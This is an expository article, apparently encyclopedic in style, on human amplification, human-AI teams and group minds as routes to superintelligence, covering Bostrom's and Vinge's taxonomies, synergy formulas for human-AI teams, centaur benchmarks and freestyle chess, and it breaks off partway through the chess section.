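# Amplified Humans, Human-Machine Teams and Group Minds as Routes to Superintelligence

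## What counts as superintelligence, and the routes to it

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This definition sets a level of performance and doesn't require a machine, although most people who use the word now have artificial intelligence in mind. Since the 1950s, a smaller group of writers has asked whether humans could reach that level, or belong to something that does, by working closely with computers, changing their brains, or forming better groups. This is usually called intelligence amplification (IA), which means raising what humans can do intellectually while keeping them part of the system. In pure AI, machines do all the thinking, even if humans set the goals or check the results.

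The words "virtually all domains" make the standard hard to meet. A chess program fails it, and a genetically enhanced genius might too. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's second chapter, one participant imagined a person far above the mathematician John von Neumann in general intelligence. Such a person could perhaps master any one field better than anyone alive, but nobody has the time or memory to master them all, so this person could still lack the breadth the definition requires. Breadth is less of an obstacle for groups, which can split the fields among their members, and for machines, which can run many copies of themselves.

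### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One is speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does, only much faster. The simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. At a millionfold speedup, it would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week.

A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A hypothetical example is a scientific community thousands of times larger than today's, organized so well that each result reaches whoever needs it. An ordinary company has collective intelligence, which is a group's ability to solve problems, measured for the group as a whole, but it falls well short of collective superintelligence.

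Quality superintelligence is harder to picture. *Quality superintelligence*, an online wiki entry by Pablo and Leo, gives Bostrom's definition as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. An example would be a mind that compares to ours as ours compares to a chimpanzee's, with some ability that humans lack and that is as useful as language.

Speed and numbers both add thinking without improving it, but they help in different ways. *Superintelligence 5*, the same reading group's summary of the next chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. A collective needs tasks that can be split into parts, and its members must spend effort communicating. Whether adding members helps much is disputed.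 One participant in the discussion had counted significant advances per scientist, found a fall of three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organization. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, though one of them conceded that the counts fit both explanations.

Two decades before Bostrom's book, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew a simpler distinction in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind running at higher speed. "Strong superhumanity" would be something more than that, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. Presumably it wouldn't. Weak superhumanity is Bostrom's speed form, and strong superhumanity is close to his quality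 form.

Vinge's two categories do not include a separate collective form, but the dog test applies to numbers as well as speed. A million networked dogs would presumably not discover algebra either. This is a real worry for any route that relies on more ordinary humans or more hours of their thought.

Bostrom's partial answer is that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is immediately good at, but share the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. A fast dog can't do research on better minds, but people already do, and faster or very well-organized people could do more of it. So the dog example shows that speed is different from quality, but it doesn't show that sped-up humans would stay on the weak side of Vinge's line forever.

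### Four proposals for amplifying intelligence

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, published a design for an "intelligence-amplifier" in 1956. Ashby reasoned that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from all the possible ones, such as the number of apples John has in his sack. Intelligence tests mostly measure the same skill, so a machine that increases a person's power to select amplifies that person's intelligence. TIME's *Science* column compared this to the way a bulldozer's engine amplifies the driver's muscles.

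Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification* describes a device with two parts. One generates candidate answers, and the other selects suitable ones, better than chance, using a criterion that comes from outside the machine. Information circulates between them until a candidate meets the criterion. The generator can be crude, since any random sequence contains all the answers if it is long enough. Selection is the hard part, and the method used makes an enormous difference. Ashby imagined looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10^73 in the visible universe. Someone testing a million atoms a second would never find it. Someone who could ask which half of the universe held the atom, and keep halving the remainder at one question a second, would find it in just over four minutes.

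Ashby thought the extra selection in amplification had to come from somewhere. Keeping a water bath at the right temperature might take 100 corrections a day, or 36,500 yes-or-no choices a year. If building a thermostat takes the equivalent of 1,000 such choices, the builder gets back in a year about 36 times the selection they put in. Much of the extra comes from the water's temperature acting on the device. The person chooses the criterion, builds the machine and steps aside. This is closer to pure AI than to what later writers meant by amplification, although the idea of amplification owes much to Ashby.

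The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted the person involved throughout. In 1957 he had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, and then needed only seconds to see the answer. He therefore proposed that humans set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data and do the routine work between decisions.

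Licklider compared human-computer symbiosis to the relationship between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can do without the other. He distinguished it from "mechanically extended man", in which the machine only extends a person's arm or eye, and from systems in which people do whatever jobs the engineers failed to automate. He expected the symbiosis to be temporary, conceding that machines would probably dominate thinking eventually. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps 15 years for symbiosis, though he added that it might be 10 or 500.

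*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defines the system much more broadly. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, listed four means by which people extend their native abilities: artifacts, language, methodology and training. He treated the person and these four means together as the unit that solves problems, and called it the H-LAM/T system (a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained). People relied on such systems long before the computer, which is only the newest artifact. Someone with a normal brain but none of the right background cannot drive through traffic or request a library book.

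Engelbart's view implies that a small improvement to a low-level process can spread to higher-level ones. He imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copies passages out of old drafts. At first it only saves typing, but soon the writer can write down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, and so starts to plan and compose differently. Engelbart doubted that native intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness. He recommended pursuing the quickest gains first and using the added effectiveness to achieve the next ones, and he wanted to begin with tools for computer programmers.

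Licklider had hoped for a partnership that would think as no human brain ever had. Vinge went further and listed this kind of work among the routes to superhuman intelligence. He pointed out that people were already doing it, mostly without recognizing it, whenever they improved access to information or communication. He thought that even in 1993, a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. Vinge judged amplification a much easier route than pure AI. He had hoped it would also be safer, but could not convince himself that it would be.

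### Two lists of routes

Vinge named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive, and Bostrom later named five. They overlap a good deal, but not perfectly.

| Vinge, 1993 | Bostrom, 2014 | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent | Artificial intelligence; whole brain emulation | Vinge gives emulation no entry of its own |
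| Large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users | Networks and organizations | Bostrom includes better institutions and incentives, with no awakening |
| Interfaces so intimate that users count as superhumanly intelligent | Brain-computer interfaces | Vinge's route does not require an implant |
| Biological improvement of the human intellect | Biological cognition | A close match; Bostrom dwells on genetic selection |

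The most important difference between Vinge's and Bostrom's lists is that they match only loosely on interfaces. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the nervous system, writes signals to it, or both. Most people who work with AI type or talk to it instead. Such a human-AI team, often called a centaur, consists of one or more humans and one or more AI systems that produce a joint answer or decision. Centaurs fit easily at the near end of Vinge's interface route. They don't clearly fit any route on Bostrom's list, though "networks and organizations" is probably the closest.

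In 1993, Vinge used "intelligence amplification" for networks and interfaces. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) applied the term to interfaces and biology, listed the internet separately, and added a route through fine-grained distributed systems, which spread computing across large numbers of small devices.

According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence, but expected emulation and biological enhancement to succeed after enough incremental progress. He thought the path to AI was less clear and possibly more abrupt, though he was writing in 2014. He also took the number of routes as a reason for confidence that one of them would work. The reading group's recap adds that most of the routes probably lead to machine superintelligence eventually, so even those that start with humans may do so.

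### Vinge's list of projects

Vinge followed his routes with a list of research projects that shows what he meant by amplification better than his definition does. One was to take problems normally left to machines, such as searching for the highest point on a surface with many dimensions, and build displays that let people use their intuition to steer the search. Another was to enter human-computer teams in chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost all humans, and Vinge asked how a human might use that strength "to get something even better". He wanted artists and graphics programs to combine their skills more fully, and decision-support software to take guidance from its users as well as give them answers. He also listed interfaces that would free people from sitting at a desk, and noted that commercial interest was already driving that work.

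Two of the projects concern groups. In the first, Vinge proposed using local networks to make teams more effective than their members, and regarding the team's activity as a "combination organism". The goal might be new "Rules of Order", like those for formal meetings, that would keep the group focused and separate each member's expertise from their ego. The second applied the same idea on a larger scale to the internet, which Vinge thought people vastly underestimated. He also listed projects outside ordinary computer science. These included nerve-connected prosthetic limbs and direct links into the brain, with rough estimates of how much data each link might carry, and experiments that would give developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

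### Tool, component or thinker

Vinge's projects include several arrangements that are easy to confuse. A tool helps a person who does the thinking. In a joint system, the person is one component, and the exchange between the two sides produces a result that neither could achieve alone. A collective can also be the thinker, and it is a group mind if it is integrated enough that one can reasonably ascribe beliefs, aims or experience to the whole and not only to its members. Tools and components differ only in degree, since, as Engelbart would argue, a person with a pencil is already a system. A rough test is to remove one part and see how much of the ability remains.

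A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. If a mathematician already has the whole argument and uses the program to catch mistakes, the program is a tool, because the proof would still exist without it, though it would be less certain. If the mathematician supplies the strategy and the program fills in thousands of cases that nobody will ever read, the proof depends on both, and the mathematician is a component. If the program finds the entire proof from a statement of the theorem, the human has only chosen the question, and the arrangement is pure AI.

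People can easily move along this scale without noticing. In the *SRG 4* discussion, one participant argued that a team of humans with ever-better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. That seems right, so a team's high score can't by itself show that the humans contributed anything.

A company is a clearer case of people as components, since no employee could run the whole business. It is arguably a thinker too, because it can adopt a policy that no single member devised, but it often thinks slowly. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can react at once, but only as an individual human. The company's own intelligence went into the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken months or years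 to develop.

The internet is a tool for someone looking up a train time, but volunteers who write an encyclopedia on it are components of a system that produces something none of them could write alone. It is less clear whether the internet as a whole is such a system. Bostrom considered it a candidate for a network that might become superintelligent, and Vinge took its anarchy as evidence of its potential. But the internet can't answer a question as a company can, because no procedure combines the activity of all its users and machines into one answer or decision. Vinge said in the 2005 talk that humanity as a whole is "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". That is easy to accept if "human" means one person, and a decent-sized firm might qualify by the same standard. Bostrom's standard for collective superintelligence is much higher, because it requires outperforming existing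 systems, including today's firms and research communities.

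## How to test a team, an augmented person or a group mind

A team's high score may not show that its human members contributed anything, so a test has to measure the parts separately as well as together and compare the results. This is fairly easy for a person working with an AI, but even choosing what to compare against takes some thought for a large group or someone with an altered brain.

### Augmentation gain and synergy

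Let H be the share of questions that a person gets right alone, A the share that an AI gets right alone, and T the share that they get right together. Two quantities follow:

- Augmentation gain = T − H
- Synergy = T − max(H, A)

Augmentation gain is how much better the person does with the AI than without it, and synergy is how much better the two do together than the stronger of them does alone. If the AI is stronger, synergy equals the augmentation gain minus the AI's lead over the person. In that case, a team that scores between the person alone and the AI alone has a positive gain but negative synergy.

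*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using data from ChatBench, an experiment with online workers. The workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw a response from one of two 2024 language models and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent, a large augmentation gain. But workers who saw GPT-4o's answers reached 85 percent, while GPT-4o alone scored 88. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, the team scored 79.5 percent and the model alone 78.7, a difference that could easily be chance.

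An experimenter who recorded only the human and team scores would have counted both pairings as successes. A test therefore needs to score the human alone, the AI alone and the team. Leaving out the AI's solo score is a common mistake. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 groups of recent chess studies and warned that evidence that people improve with an engine's help does not establish synergy.

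The choice of measure can also affect whether a team appears to outperform its AI. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, with help from an AI. The teams typically did no better than the AI alone when scored event by event, but those that used the AI as a quality check often beat it on event counts, which matter to clinicians. Both results can hold because misses and false alarms can cancel out in a count. However, someone who wanted to report synergy could pick the measure that shows it.

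### When the AI is the better party

Suppose the AI answers first and a person reviews each answer. The AI is right with probability a. The person fixes a share c of its errors and spoils a share w of its right answers. The team can end up right because the AI was right and the person left the answer alone, which has probability a(1 − w), or because the AI was wrong and the person fixed it, which has probability (1 − a)c. So:

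T = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

The AI alone scores a. Subtracting that from T gives the synergy:

T − a = (1 − a)c − aw

This is positive only when the person fixes more answers than they spoil. Rearranged, the condition is:

c/w > a/(1 − a)

For example, an AI might answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a person working alone might answer 75 correctly. If the person reviews the AI's answers, corrects half of the wrong ones and spoils a tenth of the right ones, the team gains 5 correct answers and loses 9. It scores 0.86, which is an augmentation gain of 0.11 over the person alone and a synergy of −0.04 relative to the AI alone. To break even with the AI, the person would have to be nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

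The requirement rises steeply as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy alone (a) | c/w must exceed | If c = 0.5, w must stay below | Largest possible synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 12.5% | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 5.6% | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.5% | 0.01 |

Synergy is impossible with a perfect AI. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) mentions this case and adds that a person who deferred to such an AI could still be part of a reliable process. Always deferring gives c = w = 0 and a synergy of exactly zero, so a team can avoid negative synergy this way, but the human then contributes nothing.

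The condition depends on how well the person can tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones, not on the person's own accuracy. Someone who would do badly alone may still be good at that. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives an equivalent result that is easier to remember. If the team always accepts an answer on which both parties agree, and the AI is the more accurate party, then synergy exists exactly when the human is right in more than half of the cases where the human's answer prevails over the AI's.

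They applied their theory to seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then decided. In one, 21 medical professionals read electrocardiograms with a simulated AI. The professionals alone scored 0.59, the AI 0.70 and the team 0.66. The published counts give c = 0.29 and w = 0.17, a ratio of 1.6, but synergy required 2.3. In all 102 cases where the AI was right and the final diagnosis was wrong, the clinician had started with a wrong diagnosis and kept it.

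Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies, all of them ones where the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's readiness to correct it. Their counts don't fit that explanation very well. Radiologists reading knee scans corrected about two thirds of the AI's errors, which hardly looks like excessive deference, but they also changed a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones. The first rate was 3.3 times the second, and synergy required 4.1 times. A more accurate AI makes synergy harder even if people's behavior stays the same, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change.

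People may also be worst at catching errors where the AI makes them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. This raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong. The display helped people recognize good suggestions, which does not raise c.

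### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses averages, but a good team can exploit differences in the AI's accuracy from question to question. Suppose the AI with 90 percent accuracy is always right on 80 of the 100 questions and right half the time on the other 20. If a person accepts the AI's answers to the 80 and answers the 20 with 75 percent accuracy, the team gets 95 right. Synergy is now +0.05, although the AI's overall accuracy and the person's skill are the same as before. The person has raised c to 0.75 and cut w to under 3 percent. To do this, the person has to know which 20 questions to answer, which is difficult.

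The formula's larger omission is division of labour. It describes a person checking finished answers, but Licklider and Engelbart mostly had very different kinds of collaboration in mind. Consider a doctor who notices an odd symptom and asks an AI to search the literature for it, or an engineer who knows what a customer needs and has an AI write the program. The AI alone might fail because it lacks the observation or the goal, and the person alone might fail because the work would take years. Both would then score near zero alone, and nearly all of the team's score would be synergy. Experiments on reviewing answers cannot rule this out. The synergy would also disappear if the AI could make the observation or work out the goal itself, even if people remained just as good at reviewing.

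The formula also treats c and w as fixed traits of a person, although training, fatigue and screen design can change them. It ignores the cost of the interaction too. Ferrario and colleagues propose multiplying this cost by a rate that each institution sets and subtracting the result from the gain, since an hour of a forensic examiner's time may be worth more than a small improvement in accuracy. They also point out that synergy is only relative, so two partners who perform very badly alone can achieve it by performing slightly less badly together.

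### Theories of complementarity

Many researchers call positive synergy complementarity. Much of the formal work on it is about why some pairings have it and others don't, and the most developed explanation concerns what each party knows.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, start from an ideal reasoner who knows everything the person knows and then receives the AI's information. The improvement in this reasoner's decisions is the most the AI could add. A real person gets that improvement minus a penalty for using the information badly. If the penalty is larger than the improvement, the AI's help makes the person's decisions worse.

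Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. A person flagged by only one of them, with the other not consulted, has a 6.5 percent chance of having the disease. If the two rely on separate evidence, a person flagged by both has an 83 percent chance. Where treatment requires high confidence, the two are therefore valuable together even though each is nearly useless alone. By contrast, an AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may score very well by itself but add almost nothing to the expert's judgment. So a developer can raise a model's benchmark scores without making it a better assistant, if the model only improves at things its users already know.

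In the paper that analyzed ChatBench, the same six researchers worked out what happens when people count shared evidence twice, an error called correlation neglect. A doctor who sees a shadow on a scan, and then hears from an AI that saw the same shadow, may treat the agreement as independent confirmation. The effect depends on how capable the AI is and on the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The researchers' formulas imply that, for someone who is right 75 percent of the time and fully trusts the AI, a team with an overlap of one half is the best option until the AI's own accuracy reaches about 80 percent. Above that, the AI does better alone. With an overlap of nine tenths, an AI below about 73 percent accuracy makes the same person less accurate than they would be without it.

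Kong and colleagues conclude that, for people who neglect correlation, automation eventually does better as AI improves, provided there is any overlap. This conclusion applies to people whose habits never change. An ideal reasoner in the same model always does at least as well as the AI, because more information can't hurt someone who uses it properly.

Double-counting also probably doesn't explain much of what happened in ChatBench. The estimated overlap was small, about 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama, and the data were inconsistent with workers ignoring it entirely. The clearer problem was that workers gave the AI roughly a quarter of the weight it deserved. For GPT-4o, the stronger model, the researchers simulated a better rule that mostly let the AI decide. It followed GPT-4o in 92 percent of disagreements, compared with 70 percent for the workers. This raised the team's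 accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 percent, still slightly below the 88.4 percent that GPT-4o achieved alone.

A more basic obstacle is how to combine two opinions at all. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) considered parties whose probabilities are calibrated, so that events they call 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. They proved that any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into yes-or-no answers, such as "go with whoever is more confident", will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. A successful rule therefore needs knowledge of how the parties' errors are related. An arrangement in which one party steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors does come with a guarantee. This means keeping w close to zero and accepting whatever c is left.

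Some impossibility results in this literature depend on an unusually strict standard. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, compares a team with an imaginary oracle that knows whose answer is better for every question. A team that only chooses between its members' answers can never beat this oracle, because the oracle always chooses at least as well. But nobody has such an oracle, and by the ordinary definition, a team can achieve synergy by choosing well between two answers. A team that averages numerical estimates can beat even the oracle. If the person says 8, the AI says 12 and the truth is 10, the average is closer than either estimate.

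An experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) came close to meeting the oracle standard. People answered questions with suggestions from AI systems, and these teams got 81.7 percent right, compared with slightly more than a third for humans alone. An oracle that picked the team's best AI for each question would have scored about three quarters. Only 7.7 percent of the final answers differed from both AI responses, so people contributed mainly by choosing well between them, on questions that most people could not have answered unaided.

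### Benchmarks that include the human

Most AI benchmarks test only how well the AI performs alone. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that researchers should use more "centaur evaluations", in which humans and AI solve tasks together. They reason that developers improve what benchmarks measure, so testing AI only on its own will produce AI suited to working without people.

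Their project's page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, sets out what such a test has to specify: who the human is and what training they get, what the human and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the outcome. It borrows a formula from economics, in which a firm's output depends on capital and labour:

Y = f(K, L)

Here Y is performance, K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. The three baselines are f(0, L) for the human alone, f(K, 0) for the AI alone and f(K, L) for the team. We can also use the formula to ask how much performance changes with one more minute of human time or one more unit of computing, which can't be worked out from a single score.

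In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) want a similar change, but put more weight on qualities that solo tests miss, such as asking good questions and admitting uncertainty. They would score a team on its results and on what the person learned, how much mental effort the task took, whether the person relied on the AI appropriately and how well the pair recovered from misunderstandings. They point out that some safety tests already assess human-AI teams, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

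Studies with people take more time and money than a question set, which can run overnight, because they need recruitment, payment and often ethical approval. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose three tiers: cheap solo tests for every model, simulated human partners for quick development work, and real participants for systems close to release. They concede that simulated people probably show too little bias, fatigue and emotion, which is a serious weakness because c and w depend on such things.

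A centaur leaderboard that ranked models by team score alone could also mislead, because a model could reach the top just by being better on its own, with people who only approve its answers. Ranking by augmentation gain wouldn't help either, because the gain is largest for participants who know least. To be informative, the leaderboard needs to compare each team with the f(K, 0) baseline, which is the model working alone with the same time and computing budget as the team.

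### Augmented people

The natural baseline for a drug, an implant or a genetic change is the same person without it. If a device has an off switch, one person can provide both scores. But someone who has relied on an implant for years may do worse with it off than before they had it, which would inflate the apparent gain. Using scores from before the operation can also inflate it, because people improve at tests by repeating them, and those who have had brain surgery to become cleverer will expect to do better, which may raise their scores. The standard remedy is to assign volunteers at random to the real treatment or to a sham or delayed one. Changes made before birth leave no earlier self to compare with, and their results take decades to arrive.

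The comparison should also include a simpler alternative. For example, a person with an implant that connects to an AI should do better than the same person using the same AI on a phone. If they don't, the surgery has added nothing to their abilities, however high the combined score is.

A gain on a test then has to transfer to real problems. Intelligence tests work because, in ordinary people, scores on short puzzles correlate with success at many other things. An enhancement can break that link. A device that stored digits would greatly raise its user's score for repeating lists of numbers, a common part of such tests, without making the user any better at physics. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) objects to giving AI systems tests designed for humans, and the same objection may apply to heavily augmented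 people.

Tests on real work can mislead as well. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, describes "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them quick. One of its researchers began building personal apps once an AI coding tool could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would otherwise have taken months, so the time saved was enormous. But the researcher had rarely thought such apps worth making before, so their value was modest. A fair test would use problems that people already cared about, chosen before anyone is augmented.

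IQ stops being usable as a scale at the top of the range, because a score only ranks a person against other people. Test makers give the test to a sample, set the average at 100 and usually treat 15 points as one standard deviation. If scores follow the bell curve, about one person in 30,000 reaches 160, so a sample of 2,000 will probably include nobody at that level. An IQ of 200 would correspond to one person in 76 billion, roughly nine times the number of people alive. Nobody could calibrate a test at that level, and the score doesn't describe any observed ability. Tests of strongly enhanced people would need another scale, such as how long a problem takes the best unaided experts, or how well the enhanced person does in direct competition with them.

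### Collectives

A group can fail to justify the extra effort in several ways, and testing for each requires its own baseline. The most obvious baseline is the group's best member working alone. Researchers need to identify that member from earlier problems, because the top score on any one test is partly due to luck, and choosing the top scorer afterwards makes the baseline unfairly high.

A team that beats its best member may still do worse than the same people working separately, so the second comparison is with their separate answers, pooled by a simple rule such as majority vote. This separates the benefit of organization from the benefit of numbers. Suppose five people are each right 70 percent of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of their separate answers is right about 84 percent of the time. If the same five talked for an hour as a committee and got 80 percent, they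 would have beaten every member but done worse than the vote.

If the group includes AI, it should also be compared with the AI working alone, with equal computing and equal time. Ten people who consult a model for an afternoon might ask it hundreds of questions. Comparing their result with one quick answer from the model would understate what the AI can do alone, since it could use the same budget to make many attempts and check them against each other. A group that needs a month to beat what the AI produced in a minute may still be useful, but the test should report how long the group took as well as how much better it did.

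A test of a collective is also a test of how it is organized. Ferrario represents an organization as a tree that combines members' answers two at a time until one remains. For example, an AI's output might go to an assistant and then to an expert, or the expert and the assistant might agree on a view before consulting the AI. With the members in a fixed order, there are two ways to combine three members, five ways to combine four and 4,862 ways to combine ten, not counting the choice of how much weight each opinion gets. Failure in one arrangement is therefore weak evidence against a group's potential. If testers find a successful arrangement by trying hundreds, they need to confirm the result on new problems.

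A group mind would be tested against the same baselines. These measure what a group can do, so a group could beat them all without being one mind.

### Growth with added resources

Positive synergy at one moment doesn't show that a route leads to superintelligence. A team might be slightly better than its parts today and never get much further, or lose its advantage as the AI improves. For example, a reviewer who fixes half of an AI's errors and spoils 2.5 percent of its right answers produces a synergy of about +0.03 when the AI is 90 percent accurate, but about −0.02 when it is 99 percent accurate. An experiment with the earlier AI could therefore measure synergy correctly and still be a poor guide to how the reviewer would affect the later one.

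A growth test changes the resources in steps and measures performance at each one. For a human-AI team, the resources are human time and computing, as in the centaur formula. For a collective they include the number of members, and for a brain-computer interface the amount of data it can carry. Researchers would also have to measure the AI alone at every level of computing. If the team's lead over the AI holds or widens, the humans are still contributing something that machines lack. If extra human time adds less and less until it adds nothing, the system has in effect become the AI alone. The test problems have to get harder as resources grow, because synergy can't exceed 1 − a on any fixed test and will shrink as the AI approaches a perfect score.

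The part of a job that can't go any faster limits how much the whole job can speed up. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Amdahl's law, a 1967 rule about parallel computers, under which the maximum speedup is one divided by the fraction of the job that can't go faster. If a quarter of the work has to stay at human pace, the limit is fourfold, and if a tenth does, it is tenfold. Even large speedups of the remaining work can leave the whole job well short of the limit. With a tenth of the work fixed, making the rest ten times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of about 5.3, and making it a hundred times faster gives about 9.2.

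Bostrom's speed superintelligence involved speedups of up to a million times, so a team that leaves even a thousandth of the work to people falls far short of that. However, the law doesn't limit quality, and the human part can take less time if, for example, several people work on it in parallel or enhanced people do it faster. How much of any job has to stay human is an empirical question, and the measurements are missing, as the essay's title suggests.

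It is equally unclear whether the quality of assisted work keeps rising as models improve. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, an experiment on AI-assisted work, reported that quality levels off. A reader replied that this conclusion seemed to depend on two outliers, one very high and one very low, and that removing either might change it.

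## What chess shows about human-computer teams

Chess offers the longest record of how human-machine teams fare as the machines improve. The rules have stayed the same, players write down every move, and chess programs, called engines, went from losing to the best humans to beating them easily. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. A year later, Kasparov introduced a contest much like one Vinge had proposed in 1993, in which players could use a computer during the game.

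### From advanced chess to freestyle

Kasparov called the new game advanced chess and hoped it would combine human strategy with blunder-free play. He played the first match against another leading grandmaster, Veselin Topalov, in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had an hour per game and could use the engine Fritz 5, and in two of the six games they could also consult a database of about a million earlier games. The match ended 3–3. It couldn't show how much the humans contributed, because both players had the same help and no engine played alone.

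Freestyle chess, which began in 2004, allowed teams of any size, any number of engines and advice from anyone. Eight large freestyle tournaments took place over the internet between 2005 and 2008. Grandmasters with powerful computers entered the first, but two American amateurs with three computers won it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) quotes Kasparov's explanation that the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions made up for the grandmasters' better understanding of chess. This is plausible because an engine of that time spread its effort over many possible continuations, so someone who knew which ones deserved more attention could get a better answer from the same machine.

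Also in 2005, the German correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel played three games against Hydra, then the most powerful chess supercomputer. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and Nickel could use ordinary engines to analyze. He won two games and drew the third. His rating in over-the-board chess never rose above 2128, well below grandmaster level, so his strength at the board can't explain the result.

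Nickel's win is fairly good evidence that a team could outplay the best machine in 2005, although three games is a small sample. It doesn't quite measure synergy, which would require comparing Nickel with his own engines running unaided for the same months. Machines also had successes, with an entry based on Hydra winning the second of the eight freestyle tournaments.

### Comparing the moves

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, compared the quality of the moves instead of the results. His 2013 study, the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, covered 850 performances by entrants in the eight freestyle tournaments and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. A performance was one entrant's moves in an event, or in a ten-game block of a longer match. Regan had a newer engine, Stockfish 4, analyze every position, and then used three measures:

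- Move matching is the share of moves that were also Stockfish's first choice.
- Raw error is how much worse the player's moves were than Stockfish's, on average, in units of roughly a pawn.
- Scaled error is the same average, but with mistakes counting for less when one side is already well ahead, since both people and engines make larger errors in such positions.

If the teams and the engines had been equally good, teams should have produced about 50 of the top 100 performances on each measure. They produced 85 on move matching, including 8 of the top 10, and just under half on both error measures.

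These results can differ because move matching counts every departure from Stockfish's choice equally. For example, a team that matches 70 of 100 moves and loses an average of 0.05 pawns on each of the other 30 has an average error of 0.015 pawns per move. An engine that matches 60 moves and loses an average of 0.02 pawns on each of the other 40 has an average error of 0.008. Many positions offer several moves of nearly equal value, so an engine can often disagree with Stockfish without playing any worse. For the same reason, a team that consults several engines and plays the move most of them favor will probably match another engine more often.

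The error measures are therefore a better guide to strength than move matching. Another of Regan's results supports this. When he added engines from the next five years, the teams of 2005–2008 still led in move matching, but it's hard to believe they played better than engines with five more years of development.

However, the study may slightly understate how well the teams played. The engines with the lowest error had two hours for their first 40 moves, while the freestyle players started with 60 to 90 minutes and gained 15 to 30 seconds per move. Stockfish also rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a position, so it may have marked some of the teams' deeper ideas as mistakes. Regan had chosen Stockfish to remove a bias in the teams' favor. His earlier version of the study used the engine Rybka 3 as the judge, and many teams had played with older versions of Rybka. The teams seem to have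 played about as well as the best engines of their time, and perhaps a little better.

### Which skills still mattered

Being good at chess probably didn't make someone a good partner for an engine. Krakowski and colleagues compared 112 players' results in centaur or engine tournaments with their results in conventional chess between 2000 and 2017. In engine tournaments, people choose and adjust an engine beforehand but don't intervene during the game.

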